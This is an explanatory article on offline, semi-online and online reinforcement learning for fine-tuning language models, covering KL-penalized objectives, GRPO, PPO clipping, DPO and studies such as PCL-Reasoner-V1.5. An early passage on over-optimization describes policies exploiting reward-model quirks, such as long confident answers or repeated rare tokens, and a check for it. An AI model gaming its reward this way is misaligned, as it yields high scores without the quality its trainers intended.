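# Offline and online reinforcement learning for fine-tuning large language models

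## How offline and online training work

Reinforcement learning uses scores on answers to train a model, whereas supervised training gives it correct answers to copy. Engineers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights towards a narrower aim, such as answers that people prefer or correct solutions to mathematics problems. To fine-tune with reinforcement learning, engineers take answers to a set of prompts, score them, and run an optimizer that makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

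In offline training, engineers collect and score all the answers used for training before the first weight update. In online training, the model generates new answers as it learns, and each update uses answers from the current weights or from weights a few updates old. Semi-online training lies between the two, because the model that generates answers gets the latest weights only after a set number of updates. All three usually start from the same mathematical objective.

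### The objective

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete answer sampled from a model for a prompt, including any reasoning and tool use. Classical reinforcement learning deals with long chains of actions, each of which changes what comes next. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual language-model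 setup is simpler. A dataset supplies the prompt, the whole answer counts as one action, and it receives a single score $r(x, y)$.

That score comes from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a network, usually trained on human preferences, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. A verifier checks whether an answer is right or wrong. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses both. An eight-billion-parameter reward model scores answers to open-ended requests. For mathematics, a program compares the final result with a reference answer and accepts equivalent forms, such as 1/2 for 0.5.

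Both kinds of score only approximate what engineers care about, and a strong optimizer will exploit the difference. Over-optimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an over-optimized policy scores better even on new prompts, but the measure itself is flawed. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that help nobody, and of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's output when repeated. One way to detect over-optimization is to split a preference dataset in half, fit a reward model to each half, train the policy against one model and track its score on the other. If the first score keeps rising after the second has stopped, the policy is exploiting quirks of the first model. This check can't detect flaws that both models share.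 If the human raters were biased toward long answers, for example, both models will be too.

The standard restraint is to keep the policy near where it started. Engineers freeze a copy of the model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalize the trained policy for moving away from it. KL divergence measures the distance:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

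It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows fastest when the policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference policy considers unlikely. The objective is then expected reward minus a multiple of this distance:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

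The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the KL penalty counts against reward. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem a quarter of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Raising that rate to one half increases the expected reward by 0.25 and adds a KL penalty of about $0.144\beta$. Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models against verifiers drop the penalty, which amounts to setting $\beta$ to zero.

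The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the average is over answers the policy would generate, and the policy changes with every update. An online method can sample new answers after each update, but an offline method has to estimate the same average using answers from some other distribution.

### When the data arrive, and which policy produced them

People often confuse two distinctions in this literature. Training is offline if the set of rollouts stays fixed and online if the set grows during training. A rollout is on-policy if it comes from exactly the policy being updated and off-policy if it comes from an older or different one. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), separates the two distinctions in the same way and sorts methods by where their rollouts come from.

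Whether training is offline or online does not determine whether it is on-policy. If engineers sample a dataset from the model they are about to train, training on it is offline, but the data are exactly on-policy for the first update and off-policy after that. An online system can also run off-policy all the time. *DORA* (2026), which describes a large training system, divides an online step into sampling rollouts, computing their rewards and reference probabilities, and updating the weights. A synchronous system finishes each stage before starting the next, while an asynchronous one lets the stages overlap, so a batch may mix rollouts from several versions of the policy. Policy lag is the number of weight updates between the model that generated a rollout and the model trained on it. Builders of asynchronous systems usually limit this lag. The developers of the language model Mellum2 allow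 at most two training steps, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026).

Researchers use the term "on-policy" loosely enough to cause confusion. In reinforcement learning, on-policy data comes from the exact current policy. Lambert observes that people who work on preference tuning also apply the term to any answers from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint from before preference tuning began. Another survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), classifies the online methods PPO and GRPO as on-policy. Lambert says such methods are derived as on-policy but are slightly off-policy in most actual use, which seems more accurate.

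Lanchantin and colleagues describe the difference in timing between offline and online training with a single number, $s$, which counts the weight updates between synchronizations. At each synchronization, the generating model receives a copy of the trained weights. Fully online training has $s = 1$, while offline training has $s = \infty$ because the only synchronization happens before training starts. Their semi-online runs use values of 5, 10 and 100. If the generator supplies each batch just before its update, its lag grows from zero to $s - 1$ updates, then returns to zero at the next synchronization. At $s = 10$, the generator is at most nine updates behind.

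### Policy gradients and the GRPO group

Online methods climb the objective directly. Leaving the KL term aside for a moment, expected reward is a sum over answers of probability times reward, and the weights affect only the probabilities. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of that sum is again an average over the policy's own answers, which a batch of rollouts can estimate:

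$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction in weight space that makes a token more probable. The sign of the multiplier $A$ determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. Using the raw reward as the multiplier would give the right gradient on average, but a very noisy one. With rewards of 0 and 1, for example, wrong answers would contribute nothing, and the update would depend on how many right ones the batch happened to contain. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces the noise. It leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, which makes the baseline's contributions cancel. The resulting multiplier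 is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a rollout scored than was expected for its prompt.

The two most common online methods differ mainly in how they estimate that expectation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a value model, a second network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come, so every token gets its own advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, does without the value model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt and compares them with each other:

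$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{SD}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and SD is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in rollout $i$ then receives the same $A_i$.

Take a group of eight rollouts for one mathematics problem, of which a verifier marks two correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$ and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The advantages sum to zero: two rollouts go up strongly and six go down a little. (This uses the definition in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), which divides the squared deviations by $G$. Dividing by $G - 1$ would give +1.62 and −0.54.)

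With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on the group's pass rate $p$. Correct answers get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and wrong ones get $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If only one of the eight answers had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success is weighted more heavily than a common one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, no reward differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

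Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed. It enlarges the advantages on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. This can be seen as a bias or, for the hard prompts, as a sensible emphasis. Lanchantin and colleagues leave the division out, which would make the advantages in the group above +0.75 and −0.25.

### Stale rollouts and clipping

The gradient formula assumes rollouts from the current policy. After one update, the batch comes from an earlier policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Discarding it would be wasteful, and Lambert says that one to four gradient steps per batch are common. To reuse old rollouts, one reweights them by the importance ratio, which is the probability of a token or answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

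An example with a one-token answer, say "yes", shows how the correction works. When the old policy generated a batch of 100 rollouts, "yes" had a probability of 0.10 and appeared about ten times. Training has since raised its probability to 0.40, so a fresh batch would contain about forty. The importance ratio is $0.40/0.10 = 4$, so each of the ten is counted four times. The other ninety rollouts, whose total probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60, count for two thirds each, which gives sixty. This corrects the average, but the estimate is noisier than one from a fresh batch because any chance error in the ten "yes" rollouts is multiplied by four.

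A ratio far from 1 therefore signals that the data are old relative to how fast the policy has moved. PPO responds by clipping. Its objective, for a policy with ratio $\rho_t$ at token $t$, is

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

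and the training loss is its negative. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range; 0.2 is a typical $\varepsilon$. GRPO averages the same expression over the group, puts in the group's advantages, and usually adds the KL penalty as a separate term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{J_1 + J_2 + \cdots + J_G}{G}$$

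Here $J_i$ is the expression in square brackets in the PPO objective for rollout $i$, with $A_i$ in place of every $A_t$. The loss compares the current policy with two older ones. The ratio uses $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which changes with each new batch, and the penalty uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which normally stays fixed for the whole run.

The effect of clipping on a ratio of 4 depends on the sign of the advantage, so clipping doesn't simply replace the ratio with 1.2. The table uses the advantages from the group of eight, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and one-token answers.

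| Change in probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 4 | +1.73 | 6.93 | 2.08 | 2.08 (clipped) | None: the gradient is zero |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 4 | −0.58 | −2.31 | −0.69 | −2.31 (unclipped) | Pushes down, with weight 4 |
| 0.40 to 0.10 | 0.25 | +1.73 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 0.43 (unclipped) | Pushes up, with weight 0.25 |
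| 0.40 to 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.46 | −0.46 (clipped) | None: the gradient is zero |

When the clipped term is the smaller one, it is a constant, so its gradient is zero. A good answer that has already become four times as probable therefore gets no further push from this batch, and neither does a bad answer that has already dropped to a quarter of its earlier probability. When the policy has moved the wrong way, the full gradient still applies. In the second row, a bad answer has become more probable, and the loss pushes its probability down with a weight that has no upper limit.

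Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after a synchronization, because every ratio is then 1 and PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient. In practice, the ratios may start slightly off 1, since generation software and training software can compute different probabilities from identical weights. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* tracks that discrepancy with a separate ratio. Clipping acts more often as rollouts get older. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) explains that a narrow clipping range then discards much of the useful information in stale rollouts, while a wide one allows harmful updates. Some variants cap the weight and keep the gradient, so every token still contributes, but this introduces some bias.

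PPO and GRPO compute a ratio for each token, but the reward is for the whole answer, whose probability can change greatly even when every token's ratio stays close to 1. If a 1,000-token answer becomes four times as probable, with the change spread evenly, each token's ratio is about 1.0014 and clipping has no effect. If every token instead became 1% more probable, still well within the clipping range, the whole answer would become about 21,000 times as probable. Correcting at the level of whole answers would match the reward, but *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that stale rollouts then produce very large ratios and a noisy gradient, and that clipping each ratio separately adds a bias that larger groups do not remove. One compromise is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, which gives each answer a single ratio on a per-token scale.

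### The optimum in closed form, and DPO

Offline preference training goes at the objective from the other end: it works out what the best policy must look like, and then fits the policy to data on that assumption. Let $h_\pi(x,y)$ stand for the log-ratio that the KL divergence averages: the logarithm of an answer's probability under a policy $\pi$, minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is then

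$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\, h_\pi(x,y)\big]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ and writing the log-ratio out gives something to minimize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all possible answers, and define

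$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The expression to minimize becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, in which the probability of each answer is its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

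For the earlier problem, which the reference policy solves a quarter of the time, setting $\beta = 1$ multiplies every correct answer's probability by $e \approx 2.72$ before rescaling, and the optimal policy is correct 47.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is correct 71% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9%. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds from the reference policy. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward, because the optimal policy is formed by multiplying the reference policy's probabilities.

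Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

It then adds an assumption about how people choose. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_c$ (chosen) to answer $y_r$ (rejected) is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards counts, both answers share the prompt, and so the $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. Put the trainable policy in the place of $\pi^*$, ask it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, and the DPO loss follows:

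$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the term inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.139, the predicted preference rises to 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626. To reach a predicted preference of 0.9, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Spread evenly over two answers of 200 tokens each, that is a change of less than 6% in each token's probability. Each pair influences training most while the policy still ranks its answers wrongly, and less once the gap is wide.

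The expectation in this loss is taken over a dataset of pairs. Computing it requires no samples from the current policy, no separate reward model and no importance ratio, so the answers can come from any model or from people. However, Lanchantin and colleagues note that no theorem links a given decrease in the DPO loss to an increase in expected reward. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it stays the same if both answers become half as probable, and the derivation does not determine where the lost probability goes. With a finite dataset, most possible answers never appear in any pair. Over-optimization also remains a risk without a separate reward model, because the log-ratios act as an implicit reward fitted to the same imperfect preferences.

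### Where the methods fall

The simplest offline method is usually called rejection sampling. Engineers sample several answers per prompt from the starting checkpoint, score them, and keep the best. They then run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the kept answers token by token. From the group of eight, they would keep the two correct rollouts and discard the six wrong ones. Since kept answers count as 1 and the others as 0, the first update matches the policy gradient with the raw reward as multiplier, up to a constant. Later updates don't, because the policy has changed while the dataset stays fixed. DPO would also use the wrong answers, because any of the twelve pairings of a correct and a wrong rollout can serve as a preference pair without a human rater.

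Iterative DPO repeats the offline procedure. After each pass over the prompts, the latest policy generates new answers, and training continues on pairs drawn from them. With 64,000 prompts and 64 per update, a pass takes $s = 1{,}000$ updates, which is far towards the offline end of the scale. The semi-online DPO of Lanchantin and colleagues does the same thing at much shorter intervals. The reference policy may stay fixed or be updated along with the generator. If it is updated, the penalty measures distance from the policy at the last synchronization instead of the original model.

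| Method | What an update learns from | When rollouts arrive | Which policy produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered answers | Correct or top-scoring answers | All before training | Usually the starting checkpoint |
| DPO | Pairs of chosen and rejected answers | All before training | Any model, or people |
| Iterative DPO | The same kind of pairs | Once per pass over the prompts | The policy at the end of the previous pass |
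| Semi-online DPO | The same kind of pairs | Every $s$ updates | The policy at the last synchronization |
| PPO | Rollouts with an advantage for each token | Throughout | The current policy, or one a few updates old |
| GRPO | Groups of rollouts with one advantage each | Throughout | The current policy, or one a few updates old |

Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of taste. Lambert says it does not, while Lanchantin and colleagues treat it as a reinforcement-learning method. Its loss is similar to GRPO's. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards optimizes a contrastive loss with a KL penalty. Like DPO, it raises the probability of some answers relative to others, but its answers come from the policy's own recent rollouts.

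The loss and the schedule can be chosen separately, up to a point. DPO runs at any value of $s$, including $s = 1$, where it becomes an online method. GRPO is more restricted, because the proof that PPO's token-level importance ratios leave the gradient unbiased requires an advantage for each step, and GRPO has only one for the whole answer. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore ran GRPO only at $s = 1$, using rollouts from the current model and no importance ratios.

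## The case for training on a fixed dataset

An online system must keep a generator, a scorer and an optimizer working together throughout the run. Supporters of offline training think engineers can run these components separately with little loss. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) make this argument most fully in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, supporting it with a 32-billion-parameter model for competition mathematics.

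Advocates of fixed datasets worry mainly about stability. In an online run, the policy's answers become its next training data, so an update that damages the policy also damages the next batch of data. Small numerical differences between the generation software and the training software enter the same cycle, and the reward can collapse. With a fixed dataset, a bad update can't spoil the data that later updates use.

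Offline training is also simpler to engineer. Engineers can generate all the answers with software built for fast generation, then switch to software built for large-scale training, and tune each phase separately. They don't have to copy new weights to the generators, and each machine can start a new answer as soon as it finishes an old one. They can also reuse the stored answers in many experiments, a workflow that Lu and colleagues call "infer once, train many". Comparing two learning rates online requires generating two sets of rollouts, which will differ. Offline, both runs use the same data, so the comparison takes less compute and isn't affected by differences in the data.

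Other researchers start from existing data. Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, point to large collections of human-written programs with records of whether each one ran correctly. Researchers can also choose which programs to compare, so that every group contains both a correct and an incorrect program, which online sampling can't guarantee.

For models that search the web, each rollout costs money. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) spent about $350 on search fees for 50 GRPO steps with an eight-billion-parameter model. They add that bursts of searches can hit the provider's rate limits, and that changes to the web make training less stable.

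### Why DPO spread and ILQL did not

Before DPO, offline reinforcement learning usually meant learning values. A Q-value estimates the reward still to come if the model picks a particular token now and continues well. A V-value is the same kind of estimate before the model picks. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, applied this idea to language models in a method known as ILQL. They fine-tuned one model on the dataset in the ordinary supervised way, and trained a second network to predict Q and V. During generation, the values adjust the supervised model's probability for each token $a$ after the text so far, $h$:

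$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))\big)$$

This resembles the closed-form optimum behind DPO, applied one token at a time (though here a larger $\beta$ weights reward more heavily). It is attractive because it can do better than any single example in the data. Training fits each Q-value to the immediate reward plus the next V-value, and fits V to the upper end of the Q-values in the dataset, so credit for a good ending passes back to an opening even if that opening mostly led to bad endings.

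Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the model asks questions to identify a picture. Its advantage over fine-tuning was large when the recorded dialogues were poorly suited to the reward. Under the standard reward, for which the dialogues were already close to optimal, ILQL scored −5.21 and plain fine-tuning scored −5.25. When they added a penalty for questions answered with yes or no, ILQL scored −5.57, compared with −7.48 for fine-tuning on only the best dialogues and −10.85 for fine-tuning on all of them.

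But these experiments used GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. ILQL also needed three networks for training and two for generation, and took about twice as long to train as supervised learning. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that ILQL usually did worse than a simpler offline method that imitates the dataset's answers, giving more weight to the better ones. Both methods did poorly with larger models, and offline learning added little after SFT.

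Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, suggest two reasons why value-based methods are hard to use with large language models. First, the targets for Q-values shift as the value network learns, which seems to destabilize large networks. Second, a pretrained language model outputs probabilities, so learning values requires a new output layer and loses some of what the model learned in pretraining. These are hypotheses, but they are consistent with the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), which lists value-based methods as outside the main components of language-model training.

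DPO avoids both problems because it trains the model's own token probabilities with a loss that runs on ordinary supervised-training software. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that when DPO came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open versions of the full preference-training pipeline, and most open models described as "aligned" had only been through SFT. People took until the autumn to find data and settings that worked, including surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, and Tülu 2 then showed that the method produced good chat models, and the developers of Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B adopted it or a variant. Lambert attributes its influence mostly to convenience, since it takes less compute and a newcomer can write it from scratch. He still recommends that most practitioners start preference training with this family of methods.

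Developers who train on fixed datasets disagree about how closely the data must match the policy. In November 2024, the Tülu 3 team included some answers from the model they were training. The teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, on the theory that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than where they come from. If they are right, the case for offline training is stronger, because one dataset could serve many different policies.

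Zhou and colleagues applied the recipe to research agents, which answer hard questions through long series of web searches. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 trajectories from proprietary models, then ran DPO on about 21,000 pairs of the fine-tuned model's own attempts. DPO raised scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of Chinese-language web search, the model scored 26.6, slightly above the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, a much larger agent with online training.

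Other results they list are less favorable to the offline view. WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size and had online training, scored 31.8. Online training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter successor to WebSailor from 28.3 to 44.1, although it slightly lowered the score of the smaller DeepDive-9B, from 15.7 to 15.1. The comparison is rough because these agents differ in data and base model. It supports the claim that offline training can produce a competent agent cheaply, but the strongest agents on the list had online training.

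### PCL-Reasoner-V1.5

Mathematics is a harder test for the offline view, because online training has had its best-known successes there. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on 666,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model, PCL-Reasoner-V1, was the starting policy for the offline stage.

The researchers took their questions from a public dataset for which R1-0528 had attempted each problem eight times. They kept the problems on which its answers averaged at least 32,000 tokens and at least one attempt had failed, which left 6,068. PCL-Reasoner-V1 then answered each of these eight times, giving 48,544 rollouts. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rollouts against the known results, and each got a reward of +1 or −1. The researchers dropped questions with eight right or eight wrong answers. They also dropped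 correct answers of more than 48,000 tokens, so that the policy wouldn't learn to prefer length for its own sake. That left 30,215 samples, 14,512 correct and 15,703 wrong.

The loss is short:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i R_i\,\bar{\pi}_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \bar{\pi}_\theta(y \mid x) = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps the numbers usable. If the policy gives every token of a 30,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-1373}$, but the geometric mean is 0.9. Differentiating the loss gives

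$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_i \frac{R_i\,\bar{\pi}_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

This is a policy gradient with a slightly unusual multiplier. Because the multiplier includes $\bar{\pi}$, the gradient that lowers a wrong answer's probability shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. The loss has no importance ratio, clipping or KL penalty. Training ran for 800 steps of 128 samples, or 102,400 in all, so it used each sample in the dataset about 3.4 times.

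The test used the 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), with 32 sampled answers per problem. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on the 2024 problems and from 84.2% to 85.6% on the 2025 problems. The average answer grew by 36%, to 30,560 tokens, on the 2024 problems and by 53%, to 39,835 tokens, on the 2025 problems. Most of the improvement came on problems that needed more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning.

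So offline training with a very simple loss improved a reasoning model that was already strong. Lu and colleagues also call the method a strong alternative to online training, with better stability and efficiency than GRPO. Their experiment can't establish this, because they did not run GRPO from the same starting model. They list other models built on Qwen2.5-32B, such as Skywork-OR1-32B, which was trained online and scored 82.2% and 73.3%. But PCL-Reasoner-V1 was already ahead of that model before any reinforcement learning, so its lead is stronger evidence for the value of the SFT data than for that of the offline stage.

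The gains are small. On a 30-problem test, 1.4 percentage points is less than half a problem, and the larger 2024 gain is about one and a half problems. Sampling 32 answers per problem averages out the randomness in generation, but it doesn't make up for having so few problems. Lu and colleagues also report no comparison at equal answer length, and they didn't train on the correct answers alone, which would have shown how much the wrong ones contributed.

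The starting model also depended on online training. DeepSeek trained R1 online, and the updated version, R1-0528, wrote the SFT solutions. Its failures also determined which questions entered the offline dataset. R1-0528 scores 91.4% and 87.5% on the two tests, so the finished student ended just below its teacher on both. This dependence may not matter much to someone who already has a good distilled model, but it weakens the broader conclusion that the field could do without online training, since online training supplied much of the ability that the offline stage refined.

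Lu and colleagues concede part of this. They write that offline training is generally "limited by the quality of the best examples within its static dataset", that it can't keep discovering more complex reasoning as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, and that it best suits models with a strong baseline. They are less worried about the growing mismatch between the stored answers and the policy, partly because reinforcement learning tends to change only a small fraction of a model's weights. They seem too confident about this, because a small change in weights can alter the outputs a good deal, and this policy's answers became a third to a half longer than before.

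### Code models trained on human submissions

PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 learned from its own starting model's answers. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt instead trained a model on human-written programs from CodeNet, a collection of submissions to programming problems that includes the result of running each one.

Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on a single GPU. They arranged the programs in groups of four, each with at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and gave rewards from +1 for passing every test to −1 for failing to compile. They then used the policy gradient with GRPO-style advantages, as if the policy had written the programs itself. On APPS+, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty, the seven-billion-parameter model solved these percentages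 of problems with a single attempt:

| Training of the 7B model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| SFT | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| Offline RL, GRPO-style advantages | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 |

Offline reinforcement learning produced better results than SFT on the hard problems but worse results on the easy ones. With ten attempts per problem, the competition score rose from 8.2% to 11.5% after offline training and fell to 6.3% after SFT. On MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, the 7B model did not improve.

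On APPS+, however, GRPO-style advantages left the 0.5-billion-parameter model close to its starting level of almost zero. It improved clearly only when the researchers replaced each advantage $A$ with $e^A$, which is always positive. In a group with one correct program and three equally bad ones, the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 become weights of about 5.6 and 0.56. The model then imitates all four programs, the correct one about ten times as strongly as each of the others. This is close to SFT, which did about as well, so there is little sign that learning from mistakes helped at this size.

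Anand and colleagues followed this with a broader study of six models from three families. They used 8,321 submissions to 609 problems and ten passes through the data, without any SFT first. The table gives the percentage of MBPP tasks solved at the first attempt, using the best learning rate for each model:

| Model | Before training | Best pass | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0 | 48 (4th) | 2 |
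| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 13 | 54 (2nd) | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64 | 79 (1st) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 56 | 57 (5th) | 57 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 3 | 34 (4th) | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 (1st) | 0 |

The largest gains warrant caution. Anand and colleagues report a starting score of zero for the smallest Qwen model, but Wu and colleagues measured it at 36.2% on the same benchmark. In Anand and colleagues' examples, the untrained model repeats the task and then produces stray words, so much of its rise to 48% probably came from learning to reply in the expected form. The same may be true of the larger DeepSeek model, which started at 3% while the smaller one started at 56%. The two studies agree on the 7B Qwen model's starting score, so its rise to 79% is more convincing. However, these results come from the best of many checkpoints (50 for the smallest model), apparently chosen by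 their scores on the same benchmark. On APPS, a harder benchmark, the smallest model gained 1.7 percentage points on introductory problems, 0.3 on interview problems and 0.7 on competition problems.

Anand and colleagues argue that human code is effectively on-policy for a model pretrained on human code. As evidence, they show that at the start of training the models score the dataset's tokens almost as highly as the tokens they rank first. But the models score each token given the human-written text before it, so this doesn't show that they would write such programs unaided, and the smallest model clearly did not.

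The last column of the table is the strongest evidence here against offline training. Five of the six models ended far below their peak, and three finished at zero, even though there was no loop between generation and training that could have caused this. A fixed dataset removes that source of instability but leaves others, such as repeatedly training the model against the same wrong answers. Very low learning rates prevented the collapse but also most of the improvement. Lu and colleagues report no such collapse, but their learning rate started at one millionth, at least ten times lower than the best rates for the code models that improved substantially. They also made fewer passes through the data.

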